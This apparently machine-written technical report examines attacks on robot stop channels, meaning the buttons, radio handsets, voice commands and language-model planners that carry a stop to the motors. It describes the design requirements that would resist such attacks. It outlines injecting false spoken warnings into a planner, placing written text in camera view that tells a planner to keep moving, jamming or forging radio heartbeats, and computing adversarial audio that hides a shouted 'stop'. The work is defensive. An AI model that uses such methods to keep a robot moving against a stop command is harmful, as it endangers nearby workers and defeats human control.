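# Attacks that suppress, forge or override stop commands to robots

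## How a stop command reaches a robot and how it can be attacked

People who work near a robot traditionally halt it with a red button wired to the machine. Some newer robots also accept stop commands by radio or voice, and some use a language model that decides at each step whether to continue the task. The stop channel is everything that carries a stop command from a person to the motors, including buttons, radio links, microphones and the software behind them. An attacker who interferes with this channel can keep a robot moving while someone is in front of it, or keep a working robot stopped.

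The example in this section is a hypothetical warehouse robot with a wheeled base and an arm on top. It drives between shelves in aisles it shares with staff, picks up parcels and sets them down at a packing table. The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, covers machines of this type, which can carry an arm from one job to the next and can also drive into a worker. The robot has a stop button on its chassis, a microphone and a camera, and the shift supervisor carries a handheld radio stop. Its planner, the model that chooses its next action, is a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. Real machines have all of these parts.

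### Four routes to the motors

The stop button has the shortest route, which involves no speech, radio or language model. Pressing it changes the state of two parallel circuits that lead to a safety controller, which stops the motors. According to the *Safety FAQ* from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms, the two circuits monitor each other so that a single fault cannot disable the safety function.

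The supervisor's handset sends the stop command by radio to a receiver on the robot, which passes it to the same safety controller that the button uses. Anyone else within range can transmit to that receiver too. Some designs also use a heartbeat, a signal that the handset repeats at fixed intervals. If the heartbeat is missing, the robot treats that as a stop command.

When someone speaks a stop command, a microphone picks up the sound and a speech recogniser turns it into text. A program then has to recognise the text as a stop command and tell the motion controller to slow the motors. If the speech recogniser runs on a remote server, the audio has to cross a network and the text has to come back before the program can act on it.

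When a stop goes through the planner, nobody needs to say "stop". Steinberg and Gal (2026) simulated a household robot of this design in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*. At each decision point, the robot's model received a picture of the scene, a transcript of nearby speech, the conversation so far and the current task. It then returned one of 25 actions, which included stopping, alerting a human and acknowledging a message. Because the model interprets the whole scene when it decides whether to stop, the robot can respond to a warning for which nobody wrote a rule, but any words that reach the model can also affect that decision.

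Sensors can also trigger a stop. *Robot stopping functions*, from a safety manual by the robot maker ABB, describes a presence-sensing device connected directly to a safety input on the robot's controller. The warehouse robot would have at least one such device, such as a laser scanner at ankle height.

### What happens at the motors

The international standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the motors' power. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the motors bring the robot to a controlled halt, then cuts it. A category 2 stop also brings the robot to a controlled halt, but leaves the power on so that the robot holds its position.

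The stop category affects where the arm ends up. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, in a category 0 stop each joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path, whereas a category 1 stop keeps it on the path. An arm that leaves its path while moving a parcel close to someone could hit them.

An emergency stop is the safety-rated function triggered by the red button. An ABB manual defines it as a state that takes precedence over all other robot controls, removes drive power, and lasts until someone resets it by hand. The operator then has to press a second button to switch the motors back on. Makers use different stop categories. Universal Robots uses category 1, while ABB defaults to category 0, although its manual lists category 1 as preferred. Category 2 may not serve as an emergency stop because it leaves the drives live, according to *How machines stop in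 emergency situations* in the trade magazine Control Design.

A protective stop usually starts with a sensor. Universal Robots, which also calls it a safeguard stop, makes it a category 2 stop, in which the robot stands still under monitoring with its drives powered. The robot may then restart automatically or wait for a manual reset. On some arms from the Korean maker Doosan Robotics, a setting described in the company's *Safety-rated Stop Function* lets a user resume work by nudging the arm if its tool is inside a designated zone. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, a set of company rules, requires every robot system to have both a protective stop and an independent emergency stop.

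An ordinary pause is a command within the task software. It has no safety rating and leaves the power on. A spoken "stop" produces only a pause, whatever the designers call it, unless engineers have wired the voice route into a safety-rated input. This matters for security because one more message can restart a paused robot, while restarting after an emergency stop requires a person at the controls.

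### Where software recognises a spoken stop

The simplest way to detect a spoken stop command is to look for a particular word in the transcript. Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues (2025), in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, built a speech module that does this for a UR3e, a small robot arm from Universal Robots. A cloud service transcribes the microphone's audio. Ordinary instructions reach the planner only if they end with "execute". "STOP" bypasses the planner and halts the arm, which stays still until the software detects "OKAY".

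The average delay was 1.41 seconds, give or take 0.14. A mobile base with the same delay, moving at one metre per second, would travel about 1.4 metres after the shout. The voice route bypasses the planner but is evidently still slow because the command has to pass through a transcription service. The evidence on recognition is also limited. Three speakers said "Stop" once each and the software caught all three, but a recogniser that missed half of all stops would produce the same result one time in eight.

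Oh, Jung and Kim (2025), in *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN*, used transcript matching on a Doosan arm that assembles a seven-piece puzzle. The robot sends audio in one-second pieces to Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and compares the resulting text with a short list of Korean commands, including "meomchwo" ("stop"). It accepts a command only when the recogniser reports high confidence and the spelling is close to that of a listed command. This guards against false stops, where the robot halts without a genuine command or hazard, but noise can make the robot discard a real stop command just by lowering the recogniser's confidence. Oh and colleagues report 94 per cent accuracy for Korean commands in general.

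The robot also has a physical button that disconnects the power, a stop call over ROS 2 (the message-passing software that connects the robot's programs) and an automatic stop on collision. The paper reports times under 100 milliseconds for all four methods, including the voice command. For the voice command, that figure can hold only if timing starts after recognition, because the audio arrives in one-second pieces. The same passage limits deceleration to two metres per second squared, so a robot moving faster than 0.2 metres per second could not come to a complete halt within 100 milliseconds. Anyone comparing published stop times therefore has to check where each measurement begins and ends.

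A local stop detector is a small, always-on recogniser on the robot that halts the motors without going through a network or a planner. *VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) reports 20 halts from 20 spoken stop commands, with a median delay of 210 milliseconds.

At the other extreme, a model interprets what the person wants. *HODAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. A multimodal model receives the user's speech, the camera image and the state of the task, then chooses whether to ignore the input, answer it, start planning a new task or interrupt the current one. Because the model interprets meaning, a person might halt the robot by saying "keep away from me", which a keyword list would not match.

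In one recorded episode, a user had asked the robot to find a person in black and wave. As the robot approached, that person said "Stop approaching me!" While the model was still processing the words, the rest of the software continued with the old plan and started another forward move of 0.3 metres, 1.46 seconds after the person's request. The stop took effect only after the first model gave the planner a new goal, to cease moving, and the planner issued the stop. The underlying control layer can pre-empt motion as soon as a stop command arrives, so most of the delay came from interpretation.

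In separate trials, the G1 halted and returned to a stable stand 9 times out of 10 and handled spoken corrections during movement 6 times out of 10. Chen and colleagues attribute some of the failures across their tests to the onboard recorder, which did not always capture the user's speech accurately. These failures happened without an attack, so an attacker would be targeting a system that already misses some stop commands.

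### Suppression, forgery and override

Suppression prevents the robot from receiving or recognising a genuine stop command. The result is a missed stop, which means that the robot does not halt in time after a genuine command. A late stop counts as missed because a robot that obeys two seconds late may already have hit someone.

In forgery, or spoofing, the robot receives a stop command, or a reason to stop, that no legitimate person or sensor gave. The resulting false stops waste working time and can also be physically dangerous, since a forged signal that triggers a category 0 stop can make the arm leave its path next to a person.

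In an override, the robot receives the stop command, but the attacker then uses another input to persuade or command it to continue or resume. The table maps the attacks to the warehouse robot's four routes.

| Route | Suppression | Forgery | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired button | Someone blocks the button or damages its wiring | Someone presses it without cause | Someone resets it by hand and restarts the motors |
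| Radio stop | Interference drowns the signal | A transmitter imitates the handset | A transmitter imitates a release, if the robot accepts one by radio |
| Microphone | Sound masks the word or changes the transcript | A loudspeaker plays a stop word | A loudspeaker plays the release word |
| Planner | Other input leads the model to misread the request | A false warning gives the model a reason to halt | Written text in view tells the model to carry on |

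Designers tend to think more about who can stop a robot than about who can restart it. On the UR3e of Sangchai and colleagues, a forged "OKAY" releases a halted arm as readily as a real one, and the published design does not check who is speaking. A recording could restart the arm, as could a colleague on the telephone, since "okay" is one of the most common words in English. By then, the person who called the halt may have a hand in the gripper. An emergency stop under ABB's definition avoids this weakness because it cannot be reset by sound, text or message.

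Attacks on stop commands differ from jailbreaks and from cases where a model resists being stopped. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) uses "jailbreaking" to mean getting around a language model's safeguards so that the robot carries out a harmful action. An attacker on the stop channel can instead leave the robot on its ordinary task and interfere only with attempts to stop it. When a model resists being stopped of its own accord, the fault is in the model and there is no outside attacker.

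### What an attacker needs

An attacker can reach the robot's microphone with a loudspeaker within range. Steinberg and Gal describe a hypothetical case close to the example robot, in which a warehouse arm is sorting packages and a cheap Bluetooth speaker hidden behind a shelf plays a false warning about an overheating motor. The recogniser transcribes the warning correctly, and the model halts the arm. A phone, the building's public address system or an ultrasonic speaker that people cannot hear could also work. Steinberg and Gal tested the model's response by inserting text into simulated transcripts, not by attacking a working warehouse.

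A written attack requires a printed note and a place to put it in the camera's view. The note can influence only a planner that reads text in its images, and it does not affect the button or the radio receiver.

Attacking the radio stop requires a transmitter within range. Interference may be enough to suppress a stop command, but forging one also requires a signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. An attacker with access to the robot's network may not need a transmitter, because a software stop, such as the ROS 2 call on the puzzle-assembling arm, is a network message.

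Attackers also differ in what they know. Huang and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who have the model's internals and the robot's full programming interface, from grey-box attackers, who know some components, and black-box attackers, who can only speak or type to the robot. They consider white-box attacks the most powerful and the least practical. The forged warnings in Steinberg and Gal's study are black-box attacks, because they use ordinary safety language and require no access to the model. Steinberg and Gal note that inputs computed to mislead a particular model are stronger, but require inside knowledge and transfer poorly to other acoustic conditions and other vendors' systems.

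Most of these methods reach one robot, or one room, at a time. Steinberg and Gal regard compromising a cloud transcription service as the most scalable option, because a single service may supply text to a whole fleet. The UR3e and the puzzle-assembling arm both send their audio to an outside transcription service, so a lost connection could cause either robot to miss a stop command even without an attack.

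## Deciding who may stop the robot and what silence should mean

Nobody can test a stop channel until someone has decided what the robot should do. The most important decisions are whose stop commands it obeys and what it does when signals from a person stop arriving. Machinery standards and EU law settle much of this for buttons and radio handsets, but leave a good deal open for speech and for planners.

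### Requirements for buttons and handsets

ISO 13850 is the international standard for emergency stops. *ISO13850*, a guide from the switch maker IDEC, quotes its main clauses. The stop function must work at all times and take priority over the machine's other functions. The button must be red, and the operator and anyone else who might need it must be able to reach it directly. The parts of the control system that carry out the stop must meet a reliability grade of at least performance level c, which allows fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours, or safety integrity level 1.

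After someone presses the stop button, the machine must stay stopped until a person deliberately releases the button, and the instructions must tell users to look for the reason for the stop before releasing it. Releasing the button may permit a restart but may not cause one, according to the summary in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015). ISO 13849-1, on safety-related control systems, has a similar rule for stops triggered by a safeguard such as a laser scanner. A forum post, *5.2.2 Manual reset function*, reproduces wording that defines a manual reset as a separate action that starts no motion and only lets the machine accept a start command.

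IEC 60204-1, IEC's *Safety of machinery* standard, defines the stop categories and covers emergency stops in its clause on control circuits. A table from the standard, reproduced by Certifico, refers designers to ISO 13850 for emergency stops and to IEC 62745 for wireless controls. The robot standard ISO 10218-1:2025 also refers to IEC 62745, so both documents lead a maker to the same rules for the supervisor's handset.

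The current edition of IEC 62745, IEC (2017), covers unauthorised operation, unintended commands, loss of communication and several kinds of stop. Voting on a draft second edition, IEC (2025), closed in February 2026, but the draft may still change. It requires a means of preventing unauthorised use, such as a key switch or an access code. A new cybersecurity clause sets graded levels of protection against jamming and the replay of recorded signals. A stop button on the handset must not be the machine's only emergency stop. ISO 13850 likewise requires at least one that is permanently available on the machine itself.

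The draft defines a "valid signal" as any message that passes the receiver's error checks and carries the right address. Under one of the draft's two options for error detection, the receiver may accept fewer than one corrupted message in 100 million when noise flips one bit in a thousand. That is a strict limit on accidental errors, but a forged message with a copied address and a correctly computed error code also meets the definition. Anyone buying a handset therefore has to ask separately how the receiver establishes who sent a message.

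### What EU law adds

The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 applies from 20 January 2027 and repeals the Machinery Directive the same day, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. Some guides still give the uncorrected date of 14 January. IBF Solutions lists the correction.

Manufacturers have asked for more time on security. In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) called for a delay until December 2027, when a separate EU law on the cybersecurity of digital products takes effect. The request covers the provisions on corruption and part of those on control systems, according to IBF Solutions, which also says that the supporting technical standard, prEN 50742, is late. Planning on a delay would be risky, because RISE's *Webinar*, a Swedish research institute's notice for autumn 2026, still lists cybersecurity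 among the regulation's stricter requirements that apply from 20 January 2027.

The regulation's text on EUR-Lex sets safety requirements that bear on all three attacks. On suppression, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". On override, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given the command, and stop controls have priority over start controls. On forgery, remote-controlled machinery may respond only to signals from the intended control units. The manufacturer must also identify the software and data on which safety depends and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not.

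Because of the phrase "leading to a hazardous situation", the clause on malicious attempts may not apply to a forged stop that leaves a robot idle in an aisle and puts nobody in danger. An owner who needs the robot to keep working has to write that requirement into the purchase contract.

It is also unclear which clause covers attacks that use sound or text. An attacker can use a loudspeaker or a printed note without altering any stored data, since the microphone and camera can pass on exactly what is in the room. The clause on malicious attempts therefore seems to fit these attacks better than the clause on corruption. The regulation does not yet apply, so no authority has had to enforce either reading.

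Makers who want to use AI in a safety function also don't yet know exactly which requirements they will have to meet. In July 2026 the EU amended the regulation through its Digital Omnibus on AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the European Commission must add the requirements for high-risk AI to machinery law by 2 August 2028. These would presumably cover a speech recogniser that performs a safety function. In the meantime, the existing health and safety requirements still apply in full.

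### Whether a spoken "stop" can be an emergency stop

The clauses above do not mention voice, but a microphone cannot be the kind of control they describe. The regulation requires emergency stop controls that people can identify, see and reach quickly. Under ISO 13850, people reset the function by disengaging the device they engaged. According to ISO's summary, the standard also covers wires and ropes, so the device need not be a button. Unlike a rope that people can see has stayed pulled, a spoken word leaves nothing in place to hold the stop or to release.

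Reliability is the larger obstacle. An emergency stop must be available at all times, but a voice stop fails when noise from a passing forklift drowns out the command or the cloud service loses its connection. Even the best result in the previous section, VoiceGuard's 20 halts from 20 commands, is statistically consistent with a recogniser that misses almost 14 per cent of commands.

A spoken stop therefore cannot replace the button. These clauses do not forbid adding one, though, and it would help a person with a trapped hand, who may be able to shout but not to reach the chassis. The regulation also provides for an "operational stop", which leaves the power on while the machine monitors and maintains the halt. A voice command can reasonably deliver this kind of stop. Designers should also treat a recognised "stop" as a stop command in the legal sense, which means that no later text or speech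 may cancel it.

### The silence dilemma

A radio receiver that receives no signal from the supervisor's handset cannot distinguish between the possible causes. The supervisor may see no need to stop the robot, the handset's battery may be flat, or someone may be jamming the frequency while the supervisor presses the stop button.

Designers have to choose in advance what the robot does when it receives no signal. A jammer can cause a missed stop if silence means "continue", or a false stop if silence means "stop". Better software in the receiver does not remove this problem, because under complete jamming the receiver gets no input whether or not the supervisor wants the robot to stop. Any rule that depends only on that input produces the same action in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

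More information can help only if it doesn't depend on the radio link, such as a laser scanner on the robot detecting a person in the aisle. The regulation likewise requires the control systems of autonomous mobile machines to perform their safety functions by themselves, even when a supervisor gives orders remotely. With a working scanner, a robot that has lost its radio link might reasonably move slowly to the end of the aisle before stopping. But the scanner would not warn it of a hazard that only the supervisor has noticed, such as a shelf about to collapse.

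### How heartbeats resolve it

A designer who uses a heartbeat has chosen to make the robot stop when valid messages cease. IEC 62745 calls this a passive stop. The standard calls a message that only keeps the link alive a neutral frame, because it activates no hazardous movement. Out-of-range handsets, dead batteries and interference all trigger a passive stop, so an attacker who jams the link to keep the robot moving stops it instead.

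EU law determines what silence must mean for some machines. Remote-controlled mobile machinery must stop automatically and immediately if it detects no validation signal within a specified time. An autonomous mobile machine with a supervisory function must not be able to operate while that function is inactive. The regulation is less specific about network connections in general. Losing one must not create a hazard or prevent a stop that someone has already commanded, but the designer decides how to achieve this.

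The time limit is a compromise between reacting quickly to jamming and tolerating ordinary noise. Suppose the handset sends ten messages a second, noise destroys one in a hundred at random, and the robot stops after three in a row fail to arrive. If jamming starts just after a good message, the robot reacts 0.3 seconds later. At one metre per second, it travels 30 centimetres before it begins to brake.

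| Missing messages before a stop | Distance travelled before braking | False stops from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 cm | 3 or 4 an hour |
| 3 | 30 cm | 1 in about 28 hours |
| 4 | 40 cm | 1 in about 2,800 hours |

Each extra message that the robot waits for before stopping lets it travel ten centimetres further and makes false stops about a hundred times rarer. Real interference comes in bursts, so long gaps would be more common than this calculation predicts. A survey of radio conditions at the site has to replace the one-in-a-hundred assumption before anyone sets the limit.

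Heartbeats have two weaknesses. An attacker who can forge them can keep the robot running after the real handset has stopped transmitting, so the receiver must check the origin of every heartbeat as carefully as it checks a command to move. A heartbeat also proves only that the handset is transmitting, not that anyone is watching the robot, since a handset locked in a drawer can still send valid neutral frames.

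If a robot resumed moving as soon as a lost signal returned, an attacker could jam the signal to stop it, wait for someone to reach into the arm, and set it moving again by switching the jammer off. Under the IEC draft, re-establishing the connection must not activate any hazardous movement. The operator has to take a deliberate action first, such as releasing a control and pressing it again.

The method does not work for speech, because people near a robot do not continually tell it to keep going, and silence is normal. Software can send a heartbeat from the speech recogniser to the motion controller, which lets the controller detect a crash or a lost connection to the cloud, but not a shout drowned out by noise.

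### When to obey a stop that may be forged

A stop command that arrives may come from a worker in danger or from a speaker behind a shelf. Let *p* be the probability that it is genuine, *F* the cost of a false stop and *M* the cost of missing a genuine one. If the robot obeys, it wastes *F* whenever the command was forged, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it ignores the command, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Obeying is cheaper when

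*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose *F* is 20 euros, the cost of a few minutes' lost work, and *M* is 100,000 euros. *M* is an average over all genuine stops, most of which could be ignored without harm, so it would be 100,000 euros if one ignored stop in ten led to an injury costing a million. The threshold is 20 / 100,020, or about 0.02 per cent, so the robot should obey unless forged stops outnumber genuine ones by more than about 5,000 to 1.

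The conclusion does not depend much on the price put on an injury, though people will object to setting one. Even with *M* at only 10,000, the robot should still obey when there are up to 500 forgeries for each genuine stop. Under the same rule, suspicion is weak grounds for ignoring a command. If half of all stops are forged, the suspicious features of a particular command would have to be 5,000 times as common among forgeries as among genuine commands to justify ignoring it. A strange accent or an unfamiliar voice falls far short of that ratio.

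An attacker can exploit this rule, though, by sending many forgeries, since a loudspeaker can repeat a warning all day. Enough repetitions push *p* below the threshold, and a robot following the rule would then ignore genuine stops too. Staff would probably disconnect the voice route long before the ratio reached 5,000 to 1. A robot under that kind of attack should stay parked while someone finds the loudspeaker.

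Making recovery cheaper delays that point without discarding any genuine commands. Suppose there are 100 forged stops for each genuine one. At 20 euros per false stop, obeying all of them costs 2,000 euros per genuine stop. A filter that rejects 90 per cent of forgeries but also 1 per cent of genuine stops reduces this to 1,200 euros, of which 1,000 is the expected cost of ignoring people in danger. If the owner makes each false stop ten times cheaper, perhaps by letting trained staff on the floor check the aisle and restart the robot within seconds, obeying every stop costs 200 euros per genuine stop.

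When recovery is that easy, the same filter would do more good than harm only above about 550 forgeries per genuine stop, but a filter that rejected no genuine stops would be worth having at any ratio. A cryptographic check on a handset's signal comes close to this, because it tests the sender's key rather than the plausibility of the command. The argument against letting a robot doubt stop commands applies mainly to voice and to planners, where no such key exists.

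ISO 13850 treats accidental presses similarly. Designers should preferably prevent them by placing the button away from busy areas, and may use a protective collar only when other measures are impracticable. No preventive measure may make the button harder to use. The cost rule does not apply to the button, since neither the standard nor the regulation allows a machine to judge whether a press was genuine.

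### Robots that are unsafe to halt

Unlike the robot in the example so far, some robots can cause harm when they halt. A two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors are working, so a stop that cuts their power can make it fall on the person who asked for the stop. ISO has started work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay stable.

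The cost rule needs another term for such machines. Let *D* be the expected harm from the halt itself, which occurs whether the command was genuine or forged. Obeying is then cheaper when

*p* > (*F* + *D*) / (*F* + *M*).

If one halt in fifty ends in a fall that costs 100,000 euros, *D* is 2,000 euros and the threshold rises from 0.02 per cent to about 2 per cent. Obedience then becomes the more expensive policy when forgeries outnumber genuine stops by only about 50 to 1. If *D* is as large as *M*, no value of *p* justifies the halt. The scope of ISO 13850, as summarised by ISO (2015), excludes this extreme case, in which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The regulation has a similar exception.

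For a legged robot, easier recovery is therefore not enough, because if a forged stop makes the robot fall, the damage occurs before anyone can restart it. Ignoring suspect stop commands is a poor answer here too, because genuine stops are just as urgent. It is better to change how the robot stops. The regulation requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and lets it trigger safeguarding movements where necessary. A robot could take one step to regain its balance, crouch and only then cut the power, which amounts to a category 1 stop. If crouching reduced falls to one in 2,000 halts, *D* would drop to 50 and obeying would again be justified at about 1,400 forgeries per genuine stop.

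The crouch takes time, and the robot stays powered throughout, so the stop does less for a person already caught by its arm. The designer has to test both cases. The G1 humanoid in the previous section halted and returned to a stable stand in nine trials out of ten, and that failure rate would matter a great deal next to a crowd. Stopping can also be unsafe for other machines at particular moments, including a surgical robot, which researchers have halted with forged packets. Each machine needs a defined safe state for those moments, since holding still may not be safe.

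### Anyone may stop it, but only some may restart it

The same costs explain why restarting a robot should require much stronger evidence than a stranger's shout, which is enough to justify stopping it. Leaving the robot halted for a few more minutes costs *F*, while restarting it with someone's hand in the gripper costs something like *M*. The robot should therefore restart only if the probability that the request is legitimate and the area is clear is at least *M* / (*F* + *M*), which is 99.98 per cent with the illustrative figures.

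The standards partly cover this rule. ISO 13850 requires emergency stops to be accessible to others besides the operator. Where a machine has several control positions, the regulation requires that using one locks out the others, except for their stop controls. For a restart, ISO 13850 requires a deliberate human action but doesn't specify who must take it, so a visitor who twists the button to release it meets the requirement. The owner has to add the condition that only authorised people may restart the machine.

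ISO 13850 advises against stop buttons that need a key for release, which would be the obvious way to impose that condition. IDEC explains that a key left in the button can injure the hand of someone who hits it in an emergency. The company suggests a button that each worker in the danger zone can padlock after pressing it, so that the machine stays off until the last of them has left. On the warehouse robot, a badge reader or code on the separate start control would serve a similar purpose and leave the stop button unchanged.

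The strongest practical objection to the rule is that it helps people who want to cause trouble. If anyone may stop the robot, a bored teenager in a shopping centre can do it as a prank, and if the only person authorised to restart it is in another building, each prank puts it out of action for half an hour. Restricting restarts raises *F*, and letting anyone stop the robot increases the number of false stops. The remedy is to authorise enough people to restart it. Everyone trained to work in the aisle could hold a badge that restarts a robot after an ordinary pause, while restarting after an emergency stop might require a supervisor.

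The problem gets worse if one shouted "stop" halts a hundred robots, because *F* then rises from 20 to 2,000 euros and the tolerable ratio drops to 50 to 1. ISO 13850 allows designers to limit the span of control, the group of machines that one emergency stop affects, provided that people can identify that group. A spoken stop should halt only the robots near the speaker. A command that halts the whole fleet should come from a handset or console whose identity the system can check.

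A second objection is that if an arm has stopped with someone's fingers in its gripper, waiting for an authorised person prolongs the injury. Under ISO 13850, the emergency stop must not impair functions that release a trapped person. Anyone present should be able to free the fingers by pushing the joints or opening the gripper by hand, without being able to resume the task.

Two provisions of the regulation fit the rule awkwardly. The first lets a machine in automatic mode restart without human intervention if this creates no hazard, as when a person walks out of the scanner's view. That is sensible after a protective stop, but an attacker who can forge a clear sensor reading could restart the machine without credentials. The second lets remote supervisors of autonomous machines act only when they can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or by camera. Read literally, it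 covers remote stops as well as remote starts, so an attacker who blinded the camera would also disable the supervisor's stop. Requiring a view makes sense for a restart, but the rule implies that a stop should not require one. A manufacturer should ask the authorities how they interpret the clause before building a machine that blocks remote stops when the supervisor has no view.

These choices define specific behavior that tests of the warehouse robot can check. The time limits are examples, and a risk assessment would have to set the actual ones.

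| Event | What the robot must do |
|---|---|
| Anyone presses the chassis button | Make an emergency stop and stay stopped through release of the button until a separate start command |
| The handset's heartbeat is missing for 0.3 seconds | Begin to brake, and stay halted when the signal returns |
| Anyone nearby says "stop" | Halt that robot within a stated distance and hold its position |
| Speech, text or an unknown transmitter tells a halted robot to continue | Stay halted and record the attempt |
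| A forged stop halts the robot | Stay halted until an authorised person has checked the aisle, with work resuming within one minute |
| Someone is trapped when the robot halts | Let anyone present free them by hand without resuming the task |

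## Testing whether sound can hide or change a spoken stop

The warehouse robot is supposed to halt within a stated distance when anyone nearby says "stop". An attacker can prevent that by changing the sound that reaches the microphone, either with ordinary noise or with a sound computed to mislead the speech recogniser. Researchers have done this to speech models many times, but nearly all of their experiments were run on a computer with recorded sentences. A robot's owner can learn from them what to test, but not how often the robot would miss a shouted "stop".

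### From a shout to the stop rule

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, which the software typically measures 16,000 times a second. A "stop" that lasts half a second becomes a list of 8,000 numbers, called samples. The software cuts the list into short overlapping slices and calculates how much energy each slice contains at different pitches. The speech recogniser converts these energies, called features, into text, usually a piece of a word at a time, until it produces an end marker. A stop rule then searches the text for "stop".

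A speech language model combines some of these steps. It takes the features and a written instruction, such as "transcribe the speech", and can answer a question about the audio or choose an action without first writing a transcript.

Noise that is loud enough at the same pitches as the word can change the features until they no longer resemble "stop", which engineers call masking. A crafted disturbance changes the features much less, and a person in the room may still hear the word clearly, but the recogniser outputs different text or outputs the end marker immediately. In the second case, the stop rule receives an empty transcript, as it would if nobody had spoken.

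A robot may also fail to stop even when it transcribes the command correctly. *VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that current vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, often cannot handle a user's interruptions in real time. A test therefore has to trace the command through to the motors.

### How a small loudspeaker can drown out a shout

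Masking requires no knowledge of the recogniser. It depends on how loud the two sounds are at the microphone, and there a nearby loudspeaker has a large advantage. In the open air, the level in decibels at a distance of *r* metres from a source is

*L*(*r*) = *L*(1) − 20 log₁₀ *r*,

where *L*(1) is the level at one metre. Each doubling of the distance takes off about 6 decibels.

In an illustrative case, a worker's shout measures 88 decibels at one metre and a small Bluetooth speaker measures 75 at the same distance. The worker stands 8 metres from the robot, and the speaker sits on a shelf half a metre from the robot's microphone. The shout reaches the microphone at 88 − 18 = 70 decibels and the speaker's noise at 75 + 6 = 81. Although the speaker is 13 decibels quieter at one metre, it is 11 decibels louder at the microphone, or about 3.6 times the sound pressure. The worker would have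 to come within about 2.2 metres of the robot for the shout to match the noise. At the worker's position, some 8 metres from the speaker, the noise has dropped to 57 decibels, about the level of conversation, so the worker may not notice it in a busy warehouse.

A speaker on a shelf is louder than the shout only briefly as the robot passes. If the robot moves at one metre per second and the worker is about 8 metres away, the speaker is louder for roughly 3.4 seconds. A speaker inside a parcel that the robot is carrying would stay louder for the whole journey. Indoors, echoes keep distant sounds from fading as much, so the shout would be somewhat louder relative to the speaker than the formula predicts.

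The robot's own motors also make noise close to its microphone. Förster and Holthaus (2025) discuss this noise, and microphones placed behind covering materials, as causes of poor speech recognition on robots. Both problems reduce how much noise an attacker must add, and both are cheap to fix at the design stage.

In *RealWebAssist* (2025), a test of software assistants that carry out spoken requests on websites, adding mild background noise (recorded talk and typing) raised the word error rate of Whisper Large-V3 from 1.4 to 28.1 per cent. The assistant completed 10.3 per cent of its tasks with perfect transcripts, 8.4 per cent with Whisper's transcripts and 6.5 per cent once the noise was added. The paper treats this loss as modest and credits the model's use of context to infer what the user meant, but the success rate fell by more than a third. A lone "stop" offers far less context for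 correcting an error.

### What a crafted disturbance has to achieve

Let *x* be the samples of an utterance and *f* the recogniser, so that *f*(*x*) is the text it produces. In a targeted attack, the attacker has a particular recording *x* and a chosen text *t*, and looks for the smallest disturbance *d* that produces it:

minimise ‖*d*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *d*) = *t*.

The size ‖*d*‖ is often the largest absolute value of any sample in *d*, so keeping it small limits how loud the disturbance can be. An attacker with a copy of the recogniser can calculate how a small change to each sample would affect the probability of *t*, make the changes that raise it, and repeat this thousands of times.

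An attacker can suppress a stop command by choosing any text for *t* that the stop rule ignores, such as an empty text or "shop". In that respect, suppression is easier than forgery, which requires particular words.

The difficulty is that the attacker does not have *x*. Nobody knows in advance who will shout, from where or when. An attacker who waited for the shout would have to record it, complete the calculation and play the result before a half-second word was over. The disturbance must exist beforehand and work on whatever people say, which makes it a universal attack. For a loudness limit *ε*, the attacker looks for a single *d* such that

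*f*(*x* + *d*) = *t* for nearly every utterance *x*, with ‖*d*‖ ≤ *ε*.

In practice, this means optimising *d* on a large set of recordings and checking it on others. A live shout may begin at any moment while the disturbance is playing, so a disturbance that works only when it lines up exactly with the speech is of little use against a robot. If *d*ₛ is the disturbance shifted by *s* seconds, suppression requires that *f*(*x* + *d*ₛ) contain no stop word for nearly every combination of *x* and *s*.

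### From inaudible commands to live speech

DolphinAttack, published in 2017, hid spoken commands in ultrasound. People cannot hear ultrasound, but a microphone can turn part of it into an ordinary audio signal because its output is not perfectly proportional to the pressure on it. For an input *s*, the output is roughly *as* + *bs*², where *b* is small. Squaring a mixture of two tones creates a new tone at the difference between their frequencies, so tones at 40,000 and 41,000 hertz produce a 1,000-hertz tone in the recording, in the middle of the range of speech. A later filter cannot remove this tone without also removing speech. An attacker could use this effect to forge a command or release word for a robot. Ultrasound carrying noise could also mask a shout in a room that seems quiet to people.

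In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) computed disturbances that changed a recording's transcript to a phrase they chose. The effect disappeared when they played the altered recording through a loudspeaker, and they left open whether a single disturbance could work on any recording. Later that year, in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) included simulated echoes and playback distortion in the calculation, and their sounds still worked when played through the air. *Imperio* (2019) extended the attack to rooms with widely different acoustics.

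Universal attacks on speech appeared at about the same time. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) looked for noise that would disrupt many recordings. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (2019) used Speech Commands, a public collection of single spoken words that includes "stop". Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) report in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* that early universal disturbances typically had to line up precisely with the speech, and that work from 2020 on removed this restriction.

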